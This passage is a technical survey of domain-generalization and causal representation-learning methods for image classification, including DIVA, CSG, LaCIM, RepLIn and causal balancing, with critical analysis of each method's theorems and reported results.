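The theorem leaves open whether a method might succeed on real images because of some structure those images share. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven datasets. The random seed and hyperparameters affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree on which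 models are good.

DIVA is outside the scope of the theorem because it uses class and domain labels. Ilse and colleagues also argue that the theorem doesn't apply because DIVA's three codes are independent of one another, but separate encoders make the codes independent only for a given image, not across a collection. In the archive of cows and camels, a z_d that identified the country and a z_y that identified the animal would be as strongly correlated as country and animal are.

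### What happens when the factors are correlated

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) examine VAEs whose prior treats the hidden numbers as independent although the factors behind the images are not. In one of their examples, a model with separate hidden numbers for body height and foot length would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who hardly occur in the data, lowering its likelihood. A model with one number for overall size and another for unusual proportions can fit better, because those two quantities may be independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of such data perfectly only if its code is entangled. More data would therefore not disentangle the code, since a better fit requires entanglement. Later models, including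 CSG and LaCIM, let the hidden factors be correlated.

They then trained the same six VAE methods on artificial images in which they had correlated two factors. The table gives results for object size and viewing angle. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate in the code.

| Strength of correlation | Size and viewing angle | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
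| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on two other image sets, where a strong correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 on one and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the other.

A little supervision removed much of the mixing. A linear regression from the two mixed numbers to the two factors, fitted on 100 labelled images, lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs also followed the correlation. Scanning the same tissue on two machines produces such pairs.

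These results do not apply directly to DIVA. Its graph assumes that class and domain are independent, but p(d) and p(y) are constants for labelled images, so they drop out of the training objective. An image of a cow from the first country has the priors p(z_y|cow) and p(z_d|first country), and the objective does not penalise it for being a common combination. The independence assumption matters for unlabelled images, where p(y) is the same in every domain. If p(y) assigns cows and camels a probability of 50% each, the extra term pulls the prediction for a blurred animal towards 50%, even in a country where 90% of the animals are cows.

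### Independence given the label

Even with full labels, we still have to choose what kind of independence to require. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove that if two factors are correlated, two independent codes cannot each fully identify their own factor. If one code identified the country and the other the animal, each code would help predict the other. Making them independent must therefore remove information about the country, the animal or both. The bound on DANN's errors arises for a similar reason.

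They propose instead to make the codes independent once one of the factors is known. Among cows, the class code should carry no further information about the domain code, and the same should hold within each country. In their simplest example, the task is to estimate two quantities from noisy measurements. The quantities have a correlation of 0.8, and the table gives the share of their variance that the estimates explain.

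| Method | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent codes | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Codes independent given either factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression gives a weight of 0.81 to a quantity's own measurement and 0.14 to the other quantity's measurement. The second weight helps cancel noise while the correlation lasts. Requiring independence given either factor sets that weight to zero and lowers training performance by one percentage point.

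DIVA's priors favour the same kind of independence. If z_y always followed p(z_y|y) exactly, the z_y of a cow image would contain no information about the country. But the class classifier is trained on z_y with ordinary ERM, which encourages z_y to encode any information that helps predict the class.

The archive of 200 photographs shows how the two can conflict. Suppose one number in z_y is +3 for pasture and −3 for desert, with a standard deviation of 1, so that it almost always identifies the landscape. Because 82% of cows stand in pastures and 82% of camels in deserts, the class priors can shift towards these values, which leaves an average penalty of about 2.7 per picture. But when an animal is too blurred to recognise, knowing the landscape lowers the average classification loss from 0.69 to 0.47. Multiplied by the weight of 3,500 used for the digits, this is a gain of about 780 per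 blurred picture. Storing the landscape in the class code therefore improves the objective if more than about one picture in 300 is that blurred. With β at 10, the highest value Ilse and colleagues tried, the threshold would be about one in 30. If landscape and animal were uncorrelated, the gain would be zero. This calculation covers only the objective, and actual training might behave differently.

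For images, Funke and colleagues enforce their condition with an adversarial network. They take training images that share a label, such as all the cows, and swap their codes for the other factor. The adversarial network is trained to distinguish the swapped combinations from the originals, while the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. They tested the method on photographs of faces, selected so that most men smiled and most women did not. Ordinary training failed on 49% of the rare unsmiling men, and the new method failed on 25%.

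The method needs labels for both factors, which DIVA's users have for their training images. Someone must also decide beforehand which correlations to ignore. Funke and colleagues did not use VAEs in their experiments because the ELBO pushes all the hidden numbers toward independence, which could work against the weaker condition.

### A successor that recombines the codes

*Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also separates a class code from a domain code, but it trains on new combinations of the two. Its network generates a picture from the class code of one image and the domain code of another, for instance a photographed dog in the style of a sketch. There is no correct picture to compare the result with, so a discriminator checks whether it looks real and fits the intended domain. The generated pictures then serve as extra training data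 for the classifier.

The objective is derived from the same identity as the ELBO and aims to bring the class features close to an unknown ideal version that is the same in every domain. In practice, an adversarial penalty replaces the usual KL penalty, which had lowered average accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 78.2%.

| Training on PACS | Average accuracy | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5% | 70.3% |
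| With the penalty and the recombined codes | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| Also training on the generated pictures | 84.5% | 82.7% |
| Also with an existing augmentation method | 85.4% | 82.8% |

The best rival, FACT, averaged 84.5%. As with SDA, the lead comes from the sketches. On the other three styles, both methods average about 86%. The last two rows also show that nearly half of the improvement over ERM came from additional training images, so the method is partly learned augmentation. On a larger dataset of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, the method scored 55.6%, against 53.1% for ERM and 53.9% for the best rival.

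Class frequencies differ between the styles in PACS, so these gains include data where label and domain are correlated. But nobody controlled the strength of the correlation, so the scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from breaking it. The theory also assumes that, within each class, the class features have the same distribution in every domain, and that these features are enough to determine the label. These assumptions exclude blurred images of animals. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues also assume that class frequencies vary little between domains, and they leave larger differences to other fields, such as classification with imbalanced classes.

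## CSG and LaCIM: separating causal from non-causal factors

DIVA's graph treats class and domain as independent, but two other models allow their hidden factors to be correlated. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced the Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG) in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced Latent Causal Invariance Models (LaCIM) in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*. The two models share a graph in which a hidden causal factor s, such as an animal's shape, produces the label. Both s and a hidden non-causal factor z (v in the CSG paper), such as the landscape, produce the image.

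### The shared graph

The graph splits the joint probability into three parts:

p(s, z, x, y) = p(s, z) p(x|s, z) p(y|s).

No arrow connects the image and the label. Liu and colleagues defend this with the example of a photographer who takes a picture and labels it. Distracting the photographer may change only the label, and breaking a camera sensor may change only the picture. They object to DIVA's arrow from the label to the class code because it implies that adding errors to a dataset's labels would change the objects in the pictures. This objection applies to labels that somebody wrote down, but not when the label means an animal's true species.

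The factors s and z are correlated, but neither causes the other. Desks are usually in offices and beds in bedrooms, but moving a desk into a bedroom does not turn it into a bed. Both papers therefore assume that only p(s, z) changes between domains, while p(x|s, z) and p(y|s) stay the same.

Methods such as DANN and IRM use one feature extractor for all domains. This is safe if each image could have come from only one combination of causal and non-causal factors. A blurred image that could show either a cow or a camel does not meet this condition, so no single extractor can be right about it in every domain.

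### The training objective of CSG

CSG is a VAE that models images and labels together, so its ELBO calls for an encoder q(s, z|x, y) that receives the label. At test time there is no label. Bayes' rule offers a way out, because the label depends only on s:

p(s, z|x, y) = p(s, z|x) p(y|s) / p(y|x).

Liu and colleagues train an encoder q(s, z|x) that receives only the image, and build the other encoder from it by the same formula. In place of p(y|x) they use q(y|x), the average of p(y|s) over the encoder's output. When they insert this into the ELBO, p(y|s) cancels inside the logarithm and leaves

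log q(y|x) + E[ w · log( p(s, z) p(x|s, z) / q(s, z|x) ) ], with w = p(y|s) / q(y|x),

where E averages over q(s, z|x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The second is the ELBO of a plain VAE, except that the weight w favours hidden values that agree with the label. If the encoder gives cow shapes and camel shapes 50% each and the label is "cow", then w is about 2 for the cow shapes and about 0 for the camel shapes.

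An image has thousands of pixels and only one label, so the second term, which includes image reconstruction, would far outweigh the first, the classification term. Liu and colleagues therefore scale down the second term. A perfect fit would still be optimal because it maximises both the full bound and the classification term. For a network that cannot fit perfectly, the scaling determines how much reconstruction matters relative to classification.

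### Independent priors as an intervention

A version called CSG-ind replaces the prior p(s, z) with p(s) p(z), the product of the two separate distributions, before it makes predictions. In the archive of 200 photographs, cows in pastures make up 41%, cows in deserts 9%, camels in pastures 9% and camels in deserts 41%. Under the independent prior, each combination has a probability of 25%, as if we had assigned animals to landscapes at random. In causal terms, replacing the prior is a soft intervention, which sets a variable to a random draw instead of a fixed value.

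The outline of the animal half hidden behind a bush in a pasture favours a camel by 3 to 1. With the training prior, the probability that it is a cow is about 60%. With the independent prior, the pasture has no effect and the probability drops to 25%, so CSG-ind predicts "camel". Where the old correlation persists, that prediction is wrong more than half the time. The independent prior also keeps the class frequencies of the training data, so it does not help if cows are more common in the new country.

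The two priors would normally need two encoders. Liu and colleagues train only the one for the independent prior and multiply its output by p(s, z) / (p(s) p(z)) whenever training requires the other. For a pasture, this ratio is 1.64 with a cow and 0.36 with a camel. For the half-hidden animal, it changes 0.25 for cow and 0.75 for camel to 0.41 and 0.27, which restores the 60% for cow after normalization. At test time the classifier leaves out the ratio, which removes the correlation from its predictions. A third version, CSG-DA, also trains on unlabelled images from the test domain and uses them to fit a new prior.

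### What a single domain can identify

IRM needs several domains to tell a stable correlation from an unstable one. Liu and colleagues prove that CSG can separate the factors with only one, under these conditions:

- The image is f(s, z) plus independent noise, where f is smooth and reversible.
- The label probabilities are g(s), where g is smooth and never gives two values of s the same probabilities.
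- The logarithm of the prior density and its first two derivatives are bounded.
- The noise is vanishingly small, or its distribution has a Fourier transform that is almost nowhere zero, as a Gaussian does.
- The model reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels perfectly.

The learned s is then an invertible function of the true s and does not depend on the true z. The learned z may still contain some information about the true s, but this is harmless because the classifier does not use the learned z.

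The proof has three steps:

1. The noise blurs the distribution of clean images f(s, z), and the condition on the noise makes it possible to undo the blur. The true and the learned model therefore agree on the clean images and on the label probabilities that go with each.
2. Since f is reversible, every clean image corresponds to one pair of hidden values in the true model and one pair in the learned model.
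3. If we change the landscape and keep the shape, the true label probabilities stay the same, so the learned ones must too. Because g never repeats itself, the learned s cannot have changed either.

According to a footnote in the longer version of the paper, *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020), the step for ordinary noise also requires both models to have the same noise distribution. Liu and colleagues consider this a minor requirement because noise is easier to model than f.

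The bound on the prior excludes the case in which every desk is in an office, because nobody could then tell whether the label refers to the desk or the office. Read strictly, the bound also excludes an ordinary Gaussian prior unless the hidden values stay within a bounded region, because a Gaussian's log density has no lower bound.

The condition on g is so restrictive that, where the theorem applies, s is little more than a re-encoding of the label probabilities. The probabilities of K classes contain only K − 1 free numbers, and a continuous function cannot map more dimensions into fewer without giving some different inputs the same output. With two classes, s can therefore have only one dimension. The condition also fails if two cows differ in build but everyone recognises both as cows, because both then have a probability of 1 of being labelled "cow".

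### The error in a new domain

For a CSG that has identified s, Liu and colleagues bound the average squared difference between its predictions and the best possible ones in the new domain. To leading order in the noise, it is at most

σ⁴ · A⁴ · B² · E‖∇ log( p_new(s, z) / p_train(s, z) )‖².

Here σ² is the variance of the image noise, A limits how fast the hidden values change with the image, and B limits how fast the label probabilities change with s. The last factor measures how far the new prior is from the training prior. Halving σ divides the bound by 16. The prior matters less when there is less noise, because a clear picture shows what the animal is.

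The last factor shows why an independent prior can help. Suppose s and z are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8 in training. If the correlation becomes −0.8 in the new domain, the factor is 39.5 for the training prior and 3.6 for the independent one. If the correlation stays at 0.8, the factor is zero for the training prior and still 3.6 for the independent one. The independent prior therefore makes the factor much smaller when the correlation reverses, but slightly larger when it doesn't change.

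### Results for CSG

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten zeros and ones. In training, they shifted each 0 about 5 pixels to the left and each 1 about 5 pixels to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. In one test set the digits were centred, and in the other they had random shifts with a standard deviation of 2 pixels.

The images came from PACS and from ImageCLEF-DA, which has 12 classes drawn from Caltech-256, ImageNet and Pascal VOC. For PACS, three styles formed a single training domain and the fourth was the test domain. CNBB is a causal method without a generative model. The last two columns are for methods that also trained on unlabelled test images.

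| Test | ERM | CNBB | CSG | CSG-ind | Best of four adaptation methods | CSG-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, centred | 42.9% | 54.7% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 41.9% | 97.6% |
| Digits, random shifts | 47.8% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 62.3% | 46.3% | 72.0% |
| Caltech to Pascal | 65.5% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| Pascal to Caltech | 91.2% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet to Pascal | 74.8% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
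| Pascal to ImageNet | 83.9% | 88.7% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| PACS photographs | 97.8% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| PACS art paintings | 88.1% | 73.1% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| PACS cartoons | 77.9% | 50.2% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| PACS sketches | 79.1% | 43.3% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.2% | 81.4% |

On the real images, CSG-ind matched or beat ERM in all eight tests. Replacing the prior added only 0.1 to 0.5 points, so almost all of the improvement came from plain CSG. On PACS, cartoons account for nearly three quarters of the gain. Liu and colleagues also report that a version with a single factor did worse on every task, which supports the split into s and z.

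The theorem does not readily explain the large gain on the digits. With those shifts, a digit lands on the wrong side of the centre about once in 3.5 million images, so a training set of ordinary size contains no such images. The training data therefore cannot distinguish a rule based on position from one based on shape. Something else in the design, such as the decoder, probably led the model to rely on shape. The score also varied considerably between runs (±7.4 points for CSG on centred digits).

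### LaCIM: a confounder that varies by domain

LaCIM adds an explanation of why s and z are correlated. An unobserved confounder C affects both, and a domain variable D affects C and how s and z depend on C. In an example by Sun and colleagues, the task is to tell cats from dogs, D is the person who collects the photographs, and C is the time and weather. A collector who goes out on sunny mornings brings back mostly dogs on grass, and one who prefers snowy evenings brings back mostly cats in snow. Users need to know which domain each training picture belongs to, but not the values of C or D.

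The two mechanisms p(y|s) and p(x|s, z) are the same for every collector. In an earlier version, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, write them with the do-operator:

p(y|do(s)) = p(y|s) and p(x|do(s), do(z)) = p(x|s, z).

Conditioning on s and intervening on s give the same answer because the confounder has no arrow to the label or the image and influences the label only through s. For the landscape, conditioning and intervening give different answers, as they did for cows and pastures.

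The training objective sums CSG's formula over the domains. The prior p(s, z|e) and the encoder q(s, z|x, e) depend on the domain number e, while all domains share the decoder p(x|s, z) and the classifier p(y|s). C does not appear in the objective because each domain's prior accounts for its effect.

A picture from a new domain has no domain number that the encoder would recognise. LaCIM therefore searches for the hidden values that best explain the picture,

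maximise log p(x|s, z) − λ₁‖s‖² − λ₂‖z‖² over s and z,

and predicts the label from the s it finds. The search starts from the best of several random candidates and improves it by gradient steps, so each test image requires its own optimisation. The paper prints the penalties with plus signs, which would reward large values, but gives their purpose as keeping s and z to a reasonable scale.

Up to a constant, each penalty is the log density of a Gaussian centred on zero, so the search in effect assumes an independent Gaussian prior, much as CSG-ind does. But LaCIM uses only the best pair of hidden values, where CSG-ind averages over the possible ones, so for a blurred animal it ignores the other possibility.

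### The identifiable VAE and the number of domains

LaCIM's theory builds on the identifiable VAE, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues introduced in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020). To rule out the rotations that a plain VAE allows, the identifiable VAE uses an additional observed variable that influences the latent variables, and assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another once its value is known.

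Suppose the additional variable is the domain, and there are two hidden numbers. Both have a standard deviation of 1 in the first domain, but one has a standard deviation of 2 in the second. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees leaves the first domain unchanged but gives the two numbers a correlation of magnitude 0.6 in the second. A model that requires the numbers to be independent in every domain therefore rules out the rotated version. If the standard deviations were the same in both domains, the second domain would not help rule it out.

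Sun and colleagues extend this idea to labelled data with a hidden confounder C, where s and z are independent only once C is also known. They assume additive noise, reversible functions from hidden to observed variables, a perfect fit in every training domain, and a prior from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian and gamma distributions. Under these assumptions, the model recovers the true p(y|s) and each factor's summary statistics, up to reordering and a constant shift of the statistics, without mixing s and z. For a Gaussian, the summary statistics are the hidden number and its square.

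The theorem also requires diverse domains. Let m be the number of training domains, R the number of values C can take, q the number of dimensions of a factor and k the number of parameters per dimension (two for a Gaussian, mean and variance). The condition implies

m ≥ R and m · R ≥ k · q + 1,

where k · q is for whichever factor has more parameters. For Gaussian factors, this gives the following minimum numbers of domains.

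| Dimensions of the larger factor | Domains needed if C has two values | Domains needed for the most favourable R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |
| 64 | 65 | 12 |

The domains must also differ enough in their distributions of C. If C has two values, one collector who goes out on sunny mornings 90% of the time and another who does so 10% of the time satisfy this condition. Two collectors with the same habits count as one domain. If C has three values, a collector whose habits are an exact blend of two others' also adds nothing. The parameters of s and z must also vary enough across the combinations of C and domain. Sun and colleagues show that this last requirement fails only in exceptional cases, but their result assumes unlimited data. Two collectors at 50% and 51% satisfy the condition on C but would be almost impossible to tell apart in practice.

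A user cannot check the count because C is unobserved and R is unknown. Causal balancing, which resamples the training data, has its own condition on the number of domains.

### Results for LaCIM

In simulations with known hidden variables, LaCIM recovered them better from five domains than from three, with the same total number of examples, and better than when the domains were pooled. Sun and colleagues then used three collections of images:

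- NICO contains photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow, in proportions that differ between domains.
- The coloured digits have a green 0–4 and a red 5–9 in 95% of images in one training domain and 99% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.
- ADNI contains brain scans of healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. The domains differ in age or in the level of tau, a protein marker of the disease.

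MMD-AAE is an autoencoder that aligns hidden features across domains. The undivided VAE is LaCIM without the split into s and z.

| Method | NICO, 8 domains | NICO, 14 domains | Coloured digits | ADNI by age | ADNI by tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 59.3% | 91.9% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| DANN | 58.9% | 60.1% | 84.8% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 60.8% | 64.8% | 92.5% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| DIVA | 58.8% | 58.1% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
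| IRM | 61.4% | 62.8% | 92.9% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Undivided VAE | 60.4% | 64.3% | 93.6% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
| LaCIM | 63.2% | 66.4% | 96.6% | 63.8% | 67.3% |

LaCIM had the highest score in every column. The fairest comparison is with the undivided VAE. Separating causal from non-causal factors raised the score over that model's by 2.8 and 2.1 points on NICO, 3.0 on the digits, and 1.1 and 0.7 on ADNI. If the margins in the paper are standard deviations over the ten runs, the gains on ADNI could be due to chance, but the others probably are not. Even 66.4% is modest on NICO, where guessing is right half the time.

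Sun and colleagues suggest that LaCIM did better on NICO with 14 domains than with 8 because more domains make the diversity condition easier to satisfy. But the undivided VAE improved by 3.9 points and LaCIM by only 3.2, even though the condition is irrelevant to a model that does not separate the factors.

The digit task here is also much easier than the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, on which ERM scored 17.1%. A score of 96.6% would be impossible if a quarter of the labels were wrong, so this dataset must lack the label noise that made colour the stronger cue in theirs.

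The digits and ADNI have only two training domains each, so m · R is at most 4 and k · q is at most 3. This allows only one Gaussian dimension per factor. On the digits, Sun and colleagues show the effects of at least two dimensions of s. Their theorem would cover that experiment only if each dimension had a single parameter, so the good result is hardly evidence for the theorem.

### How realistic the assumptions are

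Both theorems require that no two pairs of hidden values produce the same noise-free image. Liu and colleagues argue that real images occupy a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel patterns, on which such a reversible function can exist. Sun and colleagues point out that autoencoders can rebuild images well from short codes. But if a bush hides part of an animal, the image can be the same whether or not the animal has horns. The CSG paper itself argues that images can be ambiguous, using a drawing of stairs that can be seen from above or below. Its theorem excludes that drawing because it allows only ambiguity that comes from noise.

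The noise must be additive and independent of s and z. Film grain roughly meets these conditions, but bushes, shadows and scanner marks do not, so z has to represent them. That takes many dimensions, and LaCIM needs more training domains as the number of dimensions grows.

The label must depend only on s, and in the same way in every domain. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the labels from Indiana and Mount Sinai came from different procedures, so two identical lungs could receive different labels, and p(y|s) would differ between the hospitals. Colored MNIST with label noise violates the assumed graph in another way, because the colour follows the noisy label and so helps predict it even when the shape is known. A CSG that meets the other assumptions can fit such data only by storing colour in s.

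LaCIM's main theorem needs a reversible function from s to y, which may not exist for categorical labels such as cat and dog, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A second theorem covers categorical labels and more general priors by showing that an identifiable model can come arbitrarily close to any LaCIM with smooth enough distributions. However, this closeness is between distributions of images and labels, so two models can be close while their hidden factors differ. The number of parameters per dimension also keeps growing as the approximation gets closer. With a fixed number of domains, k · q cannot exceed m² − 1, so the second theorem seems to need more domains as well.

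Both theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so neither describes a trained network exactly. A VAE is trained on a finite sample and maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood using an approximate encoder.

### More flexible priors

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions at the cost of others. Jin, Tao and Zhai (2026), in *FlexCausal*, argue that Gaussian priors are too simple for real causal factors, which may for example have two peaks. Their model gives each concept its own block of hidden numbers, computed from the blocks of its direct causes plus noise:

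z_k = f_k(parents of z_k) + n_k.

A normalizing flow, a reversible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, models the distribution of each noise term n_k. Because the noise is additive, the density of z_k given its parents equals the density of n_k, which keeps training tractable.

FlexCausal needs concept labels and a causal graph that the user draws beforehand. It also assumes that no hidden confounder affects several concepts, which rules out the variable C that LaCIM uses to explain spurious correlation. A more flexible prior makes a good fit easier to reach, but the user still needs to know where the correlation comes from.

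### Training with real interventions

CSG-ind imitates an experiment by changing the prior. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) studies what happens when some of the training data come from a real experiment. Its artificial dataset has two binary factors, A and B. In the ordinary data, B always equals A, the extreme case that CSG's theorem excludes. In the interventional data, the experimenters set B at random. The task is to recognise A, although B is easier to see.

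Trained on 39,600 ordinary and 400 interventional examples, ERM recognised A in 99.97% of ordinary cases but only 58.56% of cases where B was random. The 400 examples contained enough information to tell the factors apart, but ERM made almost no use of it. Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, penalises statistical dependence between the features for A and B, but only on the interventional examples, where the factors are independent. The table shows accuracy when B is random, in a larger comparison. RepLIn also sampled the interventional examples more often.

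| Share of interventional data | ERM | IRM | Best of six other methods | RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 69.9% | 74.8% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 76.9% | 78.2% | 80.1% | 88.5% |

RepLIn with 5% interventional data did better than every other method did with 50%. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that a linear model trained with ERM keeps using B as long as any ordinary data remain and the signal for A is noisy.

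RepLIn's advantage shrinks in more complicated settings. With five factors and interventions on three of them, RepLIn recognised A in 95.4% of cases, compared with 79.7% for resampled ERM, when half the data were interventional and the intervention was on one particular factor. When 10% or less of the data were interventional, RepLIn was no better overall. On photographs of faces in which smiling and sex were correlated, its relative loss of accuracy under intervention was 4 to 7 points smaller than that of resampled ERM. Users must also know which factor the experimenters changed and what normally causes it, which is possible when one tissue slide is scanned on several machines but not with most archives of photographs.

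### Many causal explanations for the same images

Without an experiment, several causal models may fit the same data but disagree about interventions. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) start from this problem in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*. In their version of the coloured digits, each image shows a 0 or a 1 on a green or blue background. A hidden confounder affects both the digit and the colour, and the digit may also affect the colour. They ask how often the background would be blue if every digit were set to 1.

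The data alone cannot determine how often the background would be blue if every image showed a 1. About 42% of all images show a 1 on blue, and about 46% show a 0 on any background. Nobody knows what background those 46% would have had with a 1, so the answer could be anything from 0.42 to 0.88, a range that economists call Manski bounds. The true value in this artificial dataset is 0.60, while an ordinary VAE gives 0.81, close to the frequency of blue among the observed 1s.

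Chen and colleagues explore the range with a VAE whose discrete hidden variable represents the confounder. They add a reward γ · H to its objective, where H measures how uncertain the model is about the confounder's value in each image, and train it with different values of γ. Near γ = 0, the predicted effect of an intervention changes in proportion to γ, but the rest of the objective worsens only in proportion to γ². Reducing γ tenfold makes the change in the prediction ten times smaller and the worsening a hundred times smaller. Small changes in the training objective can therefore lead to different causal conclusions while barely worsening the fit.

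| Intervention | True value | Manski bounds | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue background, digit set to 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Blue background, digit set to 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Heavy makeup, face set to "not young" | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Heavy makeup, face set to "young" | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

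CSG and LaCIM avoid this ambiguity by assuming that there is no arrow between s and z in their graphs. Changing the animal then leaves the landscape unchanged, so the independent prior correctly describes the experiment. It would not do so if the shape affected the background, as the digit may affect the colour here. This matters less for classifying clear pictures, since p(y|s) does not depend on the prior.

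When Chen and colleagues retrained an older causal image model in the same comparison from new random starts, its results were nearly the same each time (0.62 ± 0.02 for the digit 1), even though the data were consistent with any value from 0.42 to 0.88. Stable results over ten runs, which CSG and LaCIM have on most photographs, are therefore not evidence that a model has identified the true factors.

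The causal bootstrap does not cover the whole range of possible answers, and the value of γ does not indicate which answer is right. The bootstrap's models also differ in how well they fit the data. On the digits, the typical error in the joint frequencies of digit and colour ranged from 0.007 to 0.052, depending on γ. The four frequencies average 0.25, so the larger error is about a fifth of the average, and some of the spread in the predictions may come from a poorer fit.

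## Causal balancing: resampling the training data

*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) removes a spurious correlation by resampling the training data, whereas CSG-ind changes the prior inside a generative model. A VAE estimates the hidden feature that correlates with the label, and a matching procedure then builds training batches in which every class appears about equally often with each value of that feature. Users can train any classifier on these batches with ERM, IRM or another method.

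### The balanced distribution

In the graph behind the method, the label y and a hidden non-causal feature z both cause the image:

x = f(y, z) + ε.

The function f and the noise ε stay the same in every domain, but the correlation between y and z can change. CSG and LaCIM place a hidden causal factor s between the class and the picture. In this model the label itself is the causal factor, so z has to describe everything else, including the differences between one cow and another. Wang and colleagues argue that changing an object's class almost always changes its picture, but changing the picture need not change the class. They allow for exceptions, such as when the label is the viewer's mood after seeing a picture, so that the picture causes the label.

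In the balanced distribution, all m classes are equally common, y and z are independent, and images arise from y and z as before:

p_B(x, y, z) = p(x|y, z) · p_B(z) · 1/m.

p_B(z) can be any distribution, so a balanced version of the archive of 200 photographs could contain more pastures than deserts, as long as half the animals in each landscape were cows. Unlike the independent prior of CSG-ind, the balanced distribution also equalises the class frequencies.

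### The worst-case guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove a minimax theorem. Among all classifiers that are optimal in some domain, the one that is optimal for the balanced distribution has the lowest worst-case loss across domains. The theorem has two main conditions:

- In the balanced distribution, y and z are also independent once x is known. Someone who has seen the picture would learn nothing more about the animal from being told the landscape.
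- The domains are diverse. For every domain in which y and z are correlated, the classifier that is optimal there does worse than random guessing in some other domain.

The proof compares each classifier's loss with that of random guessing, which has a cross-entropy loss of ln m in every domain. The balanced classifier's loss is ln m minus an average of KL divergences. Because KL divergences cannot be negative, the balanced classifier never does worse than guessing. The diversity condition implies that every classifier from a correlated domain does worse than guessing in at least one domain.

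That condition is very strong. Suppose, as in Colored MNIST, that a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, the optimal classifier for that domain has a loss of 1.87 in a domain where colour almost never matches, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But if colour matches only 55% of the time, the optimal classifier relies on it so little that its worst loss is 0.64, and the condition fails. The conclusion still holds in this example, because the balanced classifier has a loss of 0.56 in every domain.

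The condition also excludes domains in which y and z are independent but some classes are rarer than others, and the conclusion can fail in those domains. For example, if one of three classes looks like a mixture of the other two, it is the hardest to recognise, so the balanced classifier has its highest loss in a domain where that class is very common. Training on somewhat more examples of that class would lower the worst-case loss.

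### Matching on the propensity score

The matching comes from medical statistics. If doctors give a drug mostly to older patients, a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients confuses the effect of the drug with the effect of age. The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proposed comparing patients who had the same probability of treatment, which they called the propensity score. In causal balancing, the class takes the place of the treatment, z takes the place of the patient's age, and the image takes the place of the outcome. With several classes the score is a list of probabilities:

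s(z) = [p(y=1|z), …, p(y=m|z)].

Among pictures with the same score, the proportion of each class is the same at every value of z, so z gives no further information about the class. Matching on the score is easier than matching on z itself, because scenes that look different can have the same score. For example, a meadow and a pasture have the same score if 82% of the animals in each are cows.

The algorithm builds a batch in four steps:

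1. Draw B pictures at random from one training domain.
2. For each picture, draw a other classes at random, where a is a number from 1 to m − 1.
3. From each of these classes, add the picture in the same domain with the closest propensity score.
4. Repeat for every training domain and pool the results.

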